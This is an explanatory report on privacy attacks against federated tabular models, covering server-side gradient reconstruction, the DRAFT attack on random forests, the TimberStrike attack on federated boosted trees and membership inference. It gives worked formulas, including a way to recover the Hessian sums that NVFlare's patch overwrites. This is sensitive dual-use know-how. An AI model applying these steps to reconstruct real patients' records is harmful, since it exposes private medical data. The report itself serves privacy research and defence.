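A malicious server can also choose the weights it sends to the clients, an attack Diana and colleagues studied. The server sets up the first layer so that many neurons compute the same weighted sum of a patient's features but become active at different values of that sum.

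For simplicity, suppose that sum is the patient's age. The server makes one neuron respond to patients over 60 and another to patients over 64, in effect building a tree's thresholds into the network. If each patient has the same δ for both neurons, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the contributions of patients between those ages. E is the only one of the eight patients in that range, so dividing as before gives E's exact record.

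An earlier attack of this kind could not tell whether such a slice contained one record or several. It divided slices until they reached a width the attacker chose in advance, and gave wrong results if two records were closer together than that. Diana and colleagues added an algebraic test that certifies when a slice contains exactly one record, so the server can stop dividing that slice and concentrate on the others. In their experiments on tabular data, their attack recovered exact records and outcomes from large batches on which earlier attacks either failed or could not confirm their results.

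The attack shows that a server can reconstruct records exactly even though nobody can read them in the weights. It requires clients to accept the server's weights without checking them and send back the gradient from a single step over all their records. The server needs to know only the range of each feature. Diana and colleagues did not design the attack for FedAvg's longer local training, so it does not show that every federated network is open to exact reconstruction.

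### Comparing trees with networks

Di Gennaro and colleagues say their attack on federated boosted trees is comparable in accuracy to TabLeak, and the raw figures are close. Their attack recovered 73% to 87% of the values in a stroke dataset and 54% to 73% in a diabetes dataset, depending on the system and tree depth. TabLeak recovered 71% to 85% at a batch size of 32. Both used the same tolerance when judging whether a number had been recovered.

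But the attackers had different tasks. TabLeak's attacker is the server, which tries to recover 32 records from one client's update. The attacker on trees is another client, which tries to recover an entire training set from the trees and statistics it receives. The datasets also differed, and both kinds of attack recover categories more easily than numbers. That could explain part of the difference in results between the stroke data, which are mostly categorical, and the diabetes data, whose features are all numbers.

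Di Gennaro and colleagues' main results also lack a random baseline. This is a serious gap because the scoring for both attacks pairs each reconstructed record with a real one in the most favourable way, and a larger dataset offers more possible pairs. On Adult, random guesses rose from 53.9% correct with 8 records to 61.2% with 128. Guesses might do better still on the stroke dataset, which has more than 5,000 records, so an attacker might have guessed some of the 73% to 87% without seeing any trees.

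A fair comparison would train trees and networks on the same records, give the attacker the same role and report the same baseline for both. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no reconstruction study that did this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys attacks on tree ensembles, trained networks and gradients, but does not measure them against each other.

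There is no good evidence that trees reveal more than network updates to a server that sees each client's messages separately. The evidence that trees reveal more is stronger when the attacker is another client or an outsider, who may receive everyone's trees intact but only the mean of everyone's weights. Finished tree models also seem to reveal more than finished networks. According to Vidal and Ferry, attackers can reconstruct a random forest's training data exactly or almost exactly under realistic conditions. Attacks on finished networks mostly recover the records closest to the boundary between two classes, and the theory behind those attacks applies only to certain networks and loss functions.

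## Recovering training records from a random forest

Ferry and colleagues' attack on random forests, DRAFT (Dataset Reconstruction Attack From Trained ensembles), uses a constraint solver to match people across trees. A constraint solver is a general-purpose program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions.

The attacker needs the finished forest, including the class counts that scikit-learn stores by default, and must know which values each feature can take. The attacker does not take part in training, so anyone who receives the forest can try the attack.

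### Matching four records across two trees

Ferry and colleagues illustrate the problem with four records, each with four yes-or-no features and one of two classes:

| Record | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two trees train on all four records, the first without f1 and the second without f3. The usual greedy search can produce these leaves:

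| Tree | Tests on the path | Records in the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3 = 0, f2 = 0 | two of class 0 |
| 1 | f3 = 0, f2 = 1 | one of class 1 |
| 1 | f3 = 1 | one of class 1 |
| 2 | f2 = 1 | one of class 1 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 0 | one of class 0 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 1, f4 = 0 | one of class 0 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 1, f4 = 1 | one of class 1 |

The attacker sees only the second table and starts with four blank records, two of each class. In tree 1, one record of class 1, P, has f2 = 1 and f3 = 0, and the other, Q, has f3 = 1. In tree 2, one record of class 1 has f2 = 1, and the other has f2 = 0, f1 = 1 and f4 = 1. P must be the one with f2 = 1, so Q is the other. Q's values for f1 to f4 are therefore 1, 0, 1, 1, which exactly match record 4, although neither tree tests all four features.

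The two records of class 0 share a leaf in tree 1, so the attacker can assign them to the leaves of tree 2 in either order. One becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, which is record 2. The other becomes 0, 0, 0, with f4 unknown. For P, f1 and f4 remain unknown. The attacker has now recovered 13 of the 16 values, compared with seven from tree 1 alone and nine from tree 2 alone. Eight datasets still fit both trees, and a third tree might rule some of them out.

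### What the solver receives

With 100 records and 100 trees, nobody could do this by hand. DRAFT describes the unknown dataset with four groups of variables:

- x_ki is the value of feature i in record k.
- z_kc is 1 if record k belongs to class c, and 0 otherwise.
- y_tvkc is the number of times that leaf v of tree t contains record k as a member of class c.
- q_tkb is 1 if tree t used record k exactly b times, and 0 otherwise.

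The forest supplies n_tvc, the number of records of class c in each leaf. The solver must then satisfy these constraints:

1. Every record belongs to one class: Σ_c z_kc = 1.
2. A record counts only towards its own class: if z_kc = 0, then y_tvkc = 0 in every leaf.
3. Every leaf has the right counts: Σ_k y_tvkc = n_tvc.
4. If a leaf contains record k, the values x_k pass every test on the path to that leaf.
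5. The uses add up: q_tkb = 1 exactly when Σ_v Σ_c y_tvkc = b.

Another constraint requires exactly one feature to be 1 among the yes-or-no features that encode a category such as marital status. The fourth constraint matches each record's leaves across the trees by requiring the record to have a single set of values that fits its leaf in every tree.

If the forest was trained without bootstrapping, every tree used every record exactly once. The attacker can then read the number of records in each class from the root of any tree, and DRAFT accepts the first dataset that satisfies the constraints.

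Bootstrapping makes the counts ambiguous, because a leaf with a count of 3 may contain three people or one person drawn three times. Many more datasets fit, and DRAFT looks for the one that makes the draws most likely. When a tree makes N draws from N records, the probability that it draws a given record exactly b times is:

p_b = C(N, b) (1/N)^b (1 − 1/N)^(N − b)

Here C(N, b) is the number of ways to choose b draws out of N. With 100 records, the probability is 0.37 for no draws, 0.37 for one, 0.18 for two and 0.06 for three. More than seven draws have a probability of about one in 100,000, so Ferry and colleagues stop at seven. The solver maximises the sum of the log-probabilities over all trees and records:

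Σ_t Σ_k Σ_b q_tkb ln p_b

Suppose a leaf has a count of 2 and two records could be in it. The probability that the tree's sample contains each record once is 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14. The probability that it contains a particular one twice and the other not at all is 0.18 × 0.37 ≈ 0.07. The solver therefore chooses two different records, unless the other trees make that impossible.

This objective does not measure whether the reconstructed people are realistic. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) extends DRAFT to forests with noisy counts and points out that an attacker could add knowledge about the population to the objective.

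DRAFT can also recover numeric values such as age, but only to within an interval. If the forest's thresholds for age include 60 and 64 but none in between, the solver can place a patient between those ages, and DRAFT guesses the midpoint, 62. Forests with more trees usually have more thresholds, which makes the intervals narrower.

### How much the attack recovered

Ferry and colleagues tested DRAFT on three datasets: COMPAS (criminal offenders in Florida), Adult (census records) and Default Credit (credit card customers). They converted all features to yes-or-no form, which left 15, 20 and 22 features, respectively. They trained scikit-learn forests of 1 to 100 trees on 100 randomly chosen records, repeated each test with five different samples, and gave the solver up to five hours per run.

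Each result's score was the share of features that differed after the reconstructed records were paired with the real ones to make the total difference as small as possible. Gorgé and colleagues report that, by this measure, random guesses get 21% of the features wrong on COMPAS, 25% on Adult and 26% on Default Credit.

Without bootstrapping, the error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. Scikit-learn sets no depth limit by default, so forests this deep are not unusual. But the recovered records were exact only in their yes-or-no form. If a feature records whether someone is over 45, a perfect reconstruction still doesn't reveal the person's exact age.

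With bootstrapping, extra trees eventually stopped reducing DRAFT's error, but the attack still recovered about 90% to 95% of the data. Random guessing gets 74% to 79% right, so DRAFT removed roughly half to four-fifths of the errors that guessing would make.

For forests without a depth limit, the solver needed these average times without bootstrapping. The last two columns show how many of the five runs with bootstrapping ended without any dataset that fitted:

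| Dataset | 10 trees | 50 trees | 100 trees | Failed, 50 trees | Failed, 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 8 s | 53 s | 101 s | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | 74 s | 85 s | 196 s | 0 | 1 |
| Default Credit | 130 s | 66 s | 165 s | 2 | 4 |

Most runs with bootstrapping used the full five hours and returned a dataset without proof that it was the most likely one. The reported errors exclude failed runs, so the result for Default Credit with 100 bootstrapped trees comes from a single sample of 100 people.

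Trees of intermediate depth were sometimes harder to attack than very shallow or very deep ones. Shallow trees impose few conditions, which many datasets satisfy, so a matching dataset is easy to find. Deep trees impose enough conditions to rule out most incorrect datasets early in the search.

In further tests without bootstrapping, Ferry and colleagues increased the number of records while keeping 100 trees. The error stayed at or very close to zero. Reconstructing 1,500 COMPAS records took about two hours on average, and 750 Adult records took just under four. The tests stopped at 750 records for Adult and 500 for Default Credit because the solver's Python interface could not handle larger problems. An attacker might get around this software limit.

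A forest can expose its training data even if it predicts poorly. The forest trained on 100 COMPAS records was right for only 58% of new people, yet DRAFT recovered all 100 records. The attack relies on information the forest stores about the people it was trained on, which is there even when the forest is inaccurate for others.

### What bootstrapping hides

To find out why some error remained, Ferry and colleagues gave the solver the true records and asked only for the most likely draws, meaning which records each tree used and how often. They then discarded the true records, kept the draws and worked out which values the trees determined. They deliberately filled in all the other values wrongly. Even in this worst case, the reconstruction was nearly perfect when the forest had enough trees. The trees therefore contain nearly all the information about the records, and the difficulty is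 working out which records each tree used.

This protection depends on what the attacker already knows. In another test with bootstrapped forests, the attacker knew some features of every person, as they might from a public register. Knowing more features reduced DRAFT's errors on the remaining ones. Knowing the complete records of some people hardly helped to reconstruct the other people's records.

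Ferry and colleagues relate the protective effect to a theorem by Liu, Jia and Gong (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging*, which shows that random draws alone provide a form of differential privacy. This form allows the guarantee to fail with a probability of up to δ. For n records and T trees with k draws each, the theorem gives:

δ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^(kT)

Here δ is the probability that at least one tree draws a given person's record. For one tree with 100 draws from 100 records, δ is 0.63. For 100 such trees, it differs from 1 by less than 10^(−43), so the theorem guarantees practically no privacy for a standard forest. Liu and colleagues also prove that no smaller δ holds for every possible learning algorithm. A particular algorithm might have a smaller δ, but the remaining error in DRAFT's results does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker with a better solver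 or more than five hours might reduce it.

### Why a hard problem gives little protection

Ferry and colleagues proved that deciding whether any dataset fits a given forest is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed dataset fits, but nobody knows a method that quickly decides, for every forest, whether such a dataset exists. A method that did so could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

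The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a forest. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "u1 or not u2 or not u3", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. For each clause, the proof builds a tree that tests the clause's three variables and has one leaf for each of the eight combinations of values. The seven leaves that satisfy the clause have a count of 1, and the eighth has a count of 0. One special record has to pass through all of these trees. It can land only in leaves with a count of 1, so its values satisfy every clause.

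Six filler records per clause take up the remaining places. Extra features direct each filler record to the right tree, and one more tree ensures that exactly one record goes through all the clauses. For example, a formula with three clauses and four variables becomes a forest of four trees with 19 records and seven features. A dataset that fits this forest exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

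The NP-completeness proof concerns the hardest possible forests, but a hospital's forest comes from ordinary training. Its trees describe the same patients repeatedly, which helps the solver rule out wrong answers. NP-completeness also doesn't mean the running time must grow exponentially. In the tests without bootstrapping, it grew roughly with the number of records to the power of 1.7 on COMPAS, 1.4 on Adult and 2.4 on Default Credit. Doubling the number of records therefore multiplied the time by about 2.6 to 5.3. If the COMPAS trend continued, 10,000 records would take about two days, although nobody has tested the attack at that size.

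Faster solvers would shorten these times. Vidal and Ferry cite measurements showing that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer programs, a related class of problems, between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Ferry and colleagues also wrote DRAFT as a mixed-integer program. On COMPAS without bootstrapping, this version recovered the records about as accurately as the constraint solver, but took nearly four times as long on average for the deepest trees.

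### More varied trees reveal more

A second tree helps the attacker only if it differs from the first. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested how much this matters. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a certain type that are nearly as good as the best one. For each of six datasets, they listed thousands of small trees from the Rashomon set, all trained on the same 100 records, and ran DRAFT on selections of up to 200 trees.

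One selection method started with the best tree and added the trees whose predictions were most similar to that tree's. Another added trees whose predictions differed as much as possible from those of the trees already chosen. The second method led to more accurate reconstructions on all six datasets.

Differences in predictions are only a rough guide to how much DRAFT can recover. When Hsu and colleagues ranked the trees by their distance from the best one and picked them at even intervals, DRAFT recovered more than it did from the most varied selection. The effect of tree size depended on the number of trees. A single tree with few leaves revealed less than one with many, but a large collection of small trees revealed more than an equally large collection of big ones.

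A hospital that retrains with new settings and shares each version may reveal more of its training data each time, even if every tree seems harmless on its own. Gambs and colleagues found that combining two trees gave an attacker almost no benefit, but they had only those two trees and no solver to match records of the same person across them.

### Applying the attack to a federated forest

DRAFT assumes that all the trees are trained on the same records, but in a federated forest each hospital trains on its own patients. Gorgé and colleagues point out that if trees come from completely separate groups of people, matching people across them gains the attacker nothing over reading each tree separately. The attack therefore applies to one hospital's trees at a time.

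In the earlier example with three hospitals, the server could run DRAFT separately on each hospital's 100 trees. A hospital that receives the joint forest has only 50, 30 or 20 trees from each participant and must sort them by origin before it can do the same.

The class counts make this sorting easy, as the Hessian sums do for boosted trees. In a standard forest, the counts at the root add up to the hospital's number of records, with or without bootstrapping, so only hospitals of the same size would be hard to tell apart. Without bootstrapping, the root counts also match the hospital's number of patients in each class, which would usually differ even between hospitals of the same size.

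The risk also depends on how many trees each hospital contributes. If a joint forest contained only one tree from each of 100 hospitals, other participants could not match patients across trees. Further training rounds in which each hospital adds new trees would make matching easier, because the new trees describe the same patients again.

Ferry and colleagues did not test a federated forest, and none of their larger tests used bootstrapping. It is therefore unknown how much DRAFT would recover from a bootstrapped forest trained on thousands of patients. The attack also depends on the class counts, and Ferry and colleagues leave adapting it to forests without those counts for future work.

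Boosted trees store gradient sums instead of class counts, so DRAFT does not apply to them directly. Di Gennaro and colleagues' attack on boosted trees also targets one client's trees at a time, starting with the first tree the client trained.

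## Recovering training records from federated boosted trees

Anyone who knows how XGBoost builds trees can calculate the class counts that boosted trees leave out. TimberStrike, an attack by Di Gennaro and colleagues, relies on this calculation. The attacking client keeps the trees it receives and analyses them later on its own computer, where nobody can notice. It works out the number of patients and their outcomes from the victim's first tree, then uses the later trees to narrow down each patient's features.

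### Counting patients in the first tree

Before the first tree, every patient has the same predicted probability, the base score b, which is part of the model file described in XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*. Every patient therefore adds b(1 − b) to the Hessian sum H of their leaf, and the number of patients in the leaf is:

N = H / (b(1 − b))

The leaf value v reveals the outcomes. With the learning rate η, it gives the gradient sum:

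G = −v(H + λ) / η

A patient labelled 0 (no stroke) adds b to G, and a patient labelled 1 adds b − 1. The sum for the whole leaf is therefore Nb minus the number of patients labelled 1, which gives:

N₁ = Nb − G

Di Gennaro and colleagues use a base score of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.3 and λ = 1 in their example. The tree tests whether age is below 60 and, for older patients, whether their body mass index (BMI) is below 29. The leaf for younger patients has a Hessian sum of 1.75 and a value of about −0.382. Dividing 1.75 by 0.25 gives seven patients. G is 0.382 × 2.75 / 0.3 = 3.5, so N₁ is 3.5 − 3.5 = 0, and all seven have the label 0. The same steps work for the other leaves:

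| Leaf | H | Leaf value | Patients | G | Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 60 | 1.75 | −0.382 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Age 60 or over, BMI below 29 | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Age 60 or over, BMI 29 or over | 1 | −0.15 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The attacker now writes down 15 records, each with an exact label and a range for every feature tested on its path. This takes no guesswork and almost no computing time. Di Gennaro and colleagues also give formulas for more than two classes, but their experiments cover only yes-or-no outcomes.

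### Narrowing the ranges with later trees

After the first tree, the patients no longer share one prediction. In the example, the predicted probability is now 0.41 for the seven younger patients, 0.57 for the four in the second leaf and 0.46 for the four in the third. Their gradients differ too, with 0.41 for each younger patient and −0.43 for each patient in the second leaf. These differences help the attacker work out who is in which leaf of the second tree.

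Suppose the second tree has a single test, "BMI below 25", and its left leaf has G = 0.37 and H = 1.21. Only 11 patients could be in that leaf: the seven younger ones, whose BMI is still unknown, and the four older ones with a BMI below 29. Each has a Hessian of about 0.24, so the leaf must contain five people. Three younger and two older patients give G = 3 × 0.41 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.37, which matches the leaf's value. Any other mix of five would give a G that is off by about 0.8 or more.

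The attacker can now assign a BMI below 25 to three of the younger patients and 25 or over to the other four. Two of the older patients get a BMI below 25, and two get a BMI between 25 and 29. It doesn't matter which of the seven younger records gets which range, because they were identical until now. They now have different predictions, so the third tree can separate them further.

Real trees have many more patients and leaves, so TimberStrike leaves this puzzle to a solver. It writes each tree as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The variable x_ij is 1 if record i belongs in leaf j, and 0 otherwise. Every record must be in exactly one leaf, and that leaf must not contradict the ranges found so far. Within these limits, the solver minimises the mismatch with the sums G_j and H_j of the real leaves:

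Σ_j [ (Σ_i x_ij g_i − G_j)² + (Σ_i x_ij h_i − H_j)² ]

TimberStrike then narrows the ranges, recalculates every record's gradient and Hessian, and moves on to the victim's next tree.

Two groups of patients can have almost the same sums, so the solver sometimes picks the wrong one. TimberStrike never corrects these mistakes, and the wrong ranges affect all later trees. DRAFT, the attack on random forests, avoids this problem by searching for a dataset that fits all trees at once. The running time of TimberStrike's solver can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, so Di Gennaro and colleagues limited it to ten minutes per tree.

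### One client's records or everyone's

The attack works most directly on FedXGBllr, where the first round already gives the attacker everything it needs to reconstruct one hospital's dataset.

Flower's Bagging and Cyclic modes also allow attacks on a single hospital, but with less precision, because later trees build on those of other hospitals. To calculate a patient's gradient, the attacker needs to know which leaves the patient reaches in those trees, but has only ranges for the patient's features. TimberStrike therefore averages the values of the leaves the patient could reach, weighting each value by its leaf's Hessian sum. In Bagging, the attacker must also work out which trees came from the victim.

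In Cyclic mode, even the patient count is exact only for the client that trains first, because the next client's first tree builds on another client's tree. The error is small, though. If the earlier tree moved the predictions to between 0.41 and 0.57, as in the example, dividing H by 0.25 would undercount the patients by up to 4%.

In NVFlare's histogram mode and in FedTree, all clients build each tree together, so the attacker can reconstruct only the union of their records and can't tell which hospital treated which patient. The union includes the attacker's own records, which Di Gennaro and colleagues count in the score even though the attacker already has them. A stronger attack could enter those records into the solver as known, leaving fewer to find.

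### How much the attack recovered

Di Gennaro and colleagues trained 100-tree models with three clients in each of the five systems, using every tree depth from 3 to 8. They split the data unevenly among the clients, as it would be among real hospitals. One client acted as the attacker and, where the system allowed it, targeted one of the other two.

The experiments used two public datasets. Stroke has 5,110 records with ten features, seven of them categorical, and an outcome. Pima, a diabetes dataset, has a reported 728 records with eight numeric features and an outcome. A recovered number counted as correct if it was within 0.319 standard deviations of the true value, the same tolerance as in the TabLeak tests. On Pima, this allowed an error of 3.8 years for age and 2.5 points for BMI.

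These are the average reconstruction accuracies over the six depths:

| System | Records recovered | Stroke, first tree only | Stroke, full attack | Pima, first tree only | Pima, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedXGBllr | One client's | 77.0% | 85.9% | 63.5% | 66.9% |
| Flower Bagging | One client's | 75.8% | 79.9% | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| Flower Cyclic | One client's | 74.7% | 79.9% | 62.4% | 59.2% |
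| NVFlare, histogram mode | All clients' | 76.2% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| FedTree | All clients' | 77.1% | 86.4% | 65.5% | 72.8% |

Trees after the first improved the attack everywhere except in Flower's two modes on Pima, where they made the result worse, so an attacker there would do better to stop after the first tree. Di Gennaro and colleagues explain that the attack failed to identify the victim's trees correctly because there were so few records.

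Deeper trees made the first step more accurate, because they contain more tests. On Stroke, its average accuracy across the systems rose from 73% at depth 3 to 78% at depth 8. The full attack improved from 81% at depth 3 to 84% at depth 4 and then barely changed. Di Gennaro and colleagues attribute this plateau to the ten-minute limit, because deeper trees produced harder problems that used up the time.

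The attack did best on the features that mattered most for prediction, since the trees test those most often. For the five most important columns, including the outcome, accuracy on Stroke reached 95.6% with FedXGBllr. The paper's summary gives a range of 73% to 95.6%, but the upper figure applies only to these five columns. With all columns, the best single result was 87.6%. Four of the five columns are categorical, which makes them easier to recover. If the scoring paired the records again using only these columns, finding a real record that agreed with each reconstructed one would also have been easier.

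Adding clients did not protect the joint dataset. In a test of FedTree on the Stroke dataset, the attack's accuracy dropped slightly when the number of clients rose from three to five, then stayed almost level up to 30. One would expect this because the trees nearly match those trained on pooled data. The test did not measure how well the attack would work on one small hospital among 30 that share whole trees.

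### How much guessing could recover

Unlike Vero and colleagues, Di Gennaro and colleagues reported no random baseline, but their figures still allow a rough check.

A tree of depth 3 tests at most three of a patient's features, so the first tree contains information about at most four of the 11 columns in Stroke, including the outcome. Yet the attack scored 70% to 75% at this depth after the first tree alone. Even if it got all four columns right for every patient, it must also have got 52% to 60% of the other values right, though the tree had not tested those features for that patient. Guesses and favourable pairing must account for these correct values. The rise from the first-tree score to the full score averaged 7.2 percentage points for Stroke and 2.0 for Pima. This rise is better evidence of a leak because it came from the later trees.

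For Pima, a client could get about half the numeric values right by submitting its own patients' records as guesses. This estimate assumes that the eight features are independent and normally distributed, and that the guesses come from the same distribution as the real records. A guessed value would then be close enough to a given real one 18% of the time, and a guessed record would agree with a given real record on at least four features about 4% of the time. Among 240 real records, roughly a third of the dataset, about nine would agree that well with a given guess, and the scoring requires only one that is not yet paired with another guess.

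Flower's results on Pima, between 54% and 65%, are not far above that. FedTree's 73% is more convincing, although a larger dataset also offers more records to pair with. When Di Gennaro and colleagues added heavy noise to FedTree's histograms, the attack still scored 54%, which suggests that it can reach about this level with little real information.

Another weakness of the Stroke results is that some of the records are artificial. Only 4.87% of the people in the dataset, about 249, had a stroke, so Di Gennaro and colleagues balanced the classes using SMOTE-NC, which creates artificial stroke records by combining a real one with similar records. Balancing the whole dataset this way would take about 4,600 artificial records, which would make up nearly half of all records and about 95% of those with a stroke. Recovering an artificial record may reveal something about the patients whose records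 were combined, but it does not expose a particular person. Di Gennaro and colleagues do not report a separate score for real patients.

Neither dataset is large, and the models trained on Stroke performed poorly. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, never exceeded 0.24. The experiments show that federated trees leak patient data, but not what share of a real hospital's records an attacker could recover.

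### A rerun on a larger dataset

A search up to December 2026 found one replication from outside the original group, by NVIDIA, which develops one of the attacked systems. The attack recovered 65.8% of the values in the diabetes data, which has 768 records by NVIDIA's count. This is in line with the original results. It recovered only 8.72% of the values in a credit card dataset with 284,807 records and 30 features. NVIDIA concluded that the attack may not be a meaningful privacy risk for data like these.

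The low figure is surprising, because always guessing the average would get about 25% of normally distributed values right at the original tolerance. Real card data may not be normally distributed, but a score so far below that baseline suggests that the attack filled in the missing values badly or that NVIDIA measured accuracy differently. The solver may also have run out of time. With 256 leaves per tree, the maximum at depth 8, it would have to assign up to 73 million yes-or-no variables. NVIDIA does not report the tree depth, number of clients or time limit for the test.

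A low average also doesn't rule out harm to individuals. A customer who is alone in a leaf of the first tree is just as exposed in a table of 284,807 records as in one of 768, though large tables usually have fewer such leaves.

NVIDIA also compared the attack with its own tool for generating artificial records that protect privacy. Those records scored 51.98%, far above the attack's 8.72%, and NVIDIA took this as a sign that the attack's score is harmless. But if records designed to protect people's privacy can score that high, the score alone is not proof of either a leak or safety.

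### Why deleting the Hessian sums is not enough

According to an earlier NVIDIA guide, the tree modes that encryption could handle raised no security concerns. NVFlare 2.7.2 then fixed a client-side vulnerability in tree-based horizontal XGBoost, according to NVIDIA's *What’s New in FLARE v2.7.2*. In the updated code, clients overwrite each Hessian sum with 1 (NVIDIA, *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.xgboost.tree_based.executor*, 2022). NVIDIA expects this to weaken the TimberStrike attack substantially.

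However, an attacker can calculate the deleted sums from other numbers in the same file. XGBoost's format also includes the gain of every split ("loss_changes") and the value that every node would have as a leaf ("base_weights"). NVFlare's code leaves both unchanged. XGBoost no longer maintains a formal description of the format, but according to its current documentation, the underlying structure is the same.

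Take a node that splits in two. Let w be the node's own value and w_L and w_R the values of its children, all before multiplying by the learning rate. The unknowns are a = H_L + λ and b = H_R + λ. The children's gradient sums must add up to the parent's, which gives the first equation below. The second is the gain formula from the start, with γ = 0 and every G replaced by −w(H + λ):

a(w_L − w) + b(w_R − w) = −λw

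a(w_L² − w²) + b(w_R² − w²) = 2 · Gain − λw²

The two equations determine both unknowns as long as the three values differ. For the eight patients from the first example, the split at age 60 has w = −1/3, w_L = −1, w_R = 0.5 and a gain of 1.08. With λ = 1, the solution is a = b = 2, so both Hessian sums are 1. Each patient contributes 0.25, so there are four patients on each side, which is correct. The attacker can then find the outcomes as before and use the recovered sums to group trees by client again.

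Nobody appears to have tried this on NVFlare, and rounding in the stored numbers could make the result less precise for large nodes. NVFlare could fix this weakness by also overwriting the gains and node values, since XGBoost does not need them to make predictions.

Even then, the leaf values would remain, as they would under the protocol change that Di Gennaro and colleagues propose. In their example, a first-tree leaf value of −0.3818 fits seven patients with none labelled 1, 18 with two labelled 1, or 29 with four labelled 1. The attacker would no longer know the exact number, but could still rule out most combinations.

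### What a curious server could do

Di Gennaro and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy. If its operator were curious, hospitals that share whole trees would be more exposed than the study's results suggest. In Flower Labs' *Code source de flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedxgb_bagging* (2025), the server receives each client's trees in a separate reply, so there is no need to infer which trees belong together, which is the step that went wrong on Pima. In Bagging, all clients train their first trees from the same base score, so the server can count every hospital's patients and outcomes exactly after one round. It can also label every record it reconstructs with the hospital's name.

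The server would still have to estimate how one hospital's patients score in the other hospitals' trees, so its results for the later trees would not be exact either. Unlike a client, it also has no patient records of its own to help it guess the missing values.

With unencrypted histograms, the server learns much more. A finished tree shows only the tests that training chose, but a histogram contains sums for every feature at every node the clients are trying to split. Recall that hospital 1 treated patients A, B, E and F. After the split at age 60, only E and F remain in its right node. Suppose the blood pressure bins are "below 140" and "140 or over". Hospital 1 then sends these sums for that node:

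| Bin | G | H | What the server can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60–69 | 0 | 0.5 | Two patients, one with a stroke |
| Blood pressure below 140 | 0.5 | 0.25 | One patient, no stroke |
| Blood pressure 140 or over | −0.5 | 0.25 | One patient, with a stroke |

Together, these sums show that both patients are in their sixties. F has a blood pressure below 140 and had no stroke, while E has a higher blood pressure and had a stroke. With 30 features, the server could recover the ranges for the other 28 in the same way, including those the tree never tests. With 256 bins per feature, many of these ranges would be narrow.

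Later trees make it easier to link a patient's values in larger nodes, because after several trees many patients have a gradient that few others share. If such a patient is alone in a bin, the bin's G equals that patient's gradient. The same number appears for every other feature where the patient is alone in a bin, so the server can put the record together by searching for matching numbers, without a solver.

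According to the *Tree Models* documentation for the open-source federated learning framework FATE, gradient and Hessian sums sometimes allow others to infer features and labels. FATE therefore uses secure aggregation for horizontal training. A curious server could still try to reconstruct the union of all clients' records from the total histogram, but it could no longer tell which hospital a patient came from.

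## Finding out whether a person's record was used

Membership inference, which tests whether a known record was in the training data, can do harm when everyone in those data has something in common. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an employer who finds out that a job applicant was a patient at a cancer centre and hires someone else to save on healthcare costs. The employer would first need to know much of the applicant's medical record, though small errors in the record barely weakened the attack in tests on logistic regression.

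In federated learning, the harm also depends on whether the attacker can tie a tree to one client. If one client is an HIV clinic, an attacker who knows which trees it sent can learn a person's diagnosis by finding that their record was used to train those trees. When the clients are ten general hospitals, finding that a record was used reveals little more than that the person went to a hospital.

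### How one patient changes a tree

Patient F, the 66-year-old with a blood pressure of 125, had no stroke. In the tree trained on all eight patients, the test "blood pressure below 127.5" serves only to separate F from E, G and H. Without F, the test on age alone would separate the two classes perfectly, and training would stop there. Someone who enters F's details into the tree therefore gets a stroke risk of 0% if F was in the training data and 100% if not.

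A single record with an unusual combination of features and outcome can make a tree grow a new branch. Truex and colleagues see this sensitivity as the reason trees are prone to membership inference.

Patient A, who is 38 and had no stroke, is much harder to detect. The tree gives A a risk of 0% whether or not A's record was used in training, because B, C and D alone keep that leaf pure. A confident prediction is evidence of membership only if it would have been less confident without that person's record.

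An attacker who can read the tree can sometimes rule out that a person's record was used. The leaf for people under 60 contains four patients, none of whom had a stroke, so a 50-year-old who had a stroke cannot have been among the eight patients.

Truex and colleagues also compared types of model by the attack's precision, the share of flagged records that were in the training data. The attack was most precise against decision trees on six of seven datasets. On Adult, its precision was 55.5% against a decision tree and 50.3% against a neural network, while guessing would give about 50%. On the seventh dataset, where the models sort shoppers into 100 profiles, the attack was slightly more precise against the neural network (93.5%) than against the decision tree (92.2%). The comparison is loose because the neural network figures came from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

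### Measuring the distance to the nearest threshold

Thresholds also give members away. Training usually places a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the node, so it never falls right next to a patient the tree has learned from, unless another patient has almost the same value. It can easily fall right next to a new patient. Akbarian and Aminifar (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack in Random Forests*, based an attack on this difference. For each record, the attacker does the following:

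1. Start with the full range of every numeric feature.
2. Follow the record through each tree and narrow the ranges at every test on its path.
3. Keep only the part of each range that all the trees have in common.
4. For each feature, measure the distance from the record's value to the nearer end of the range and to the farther end.

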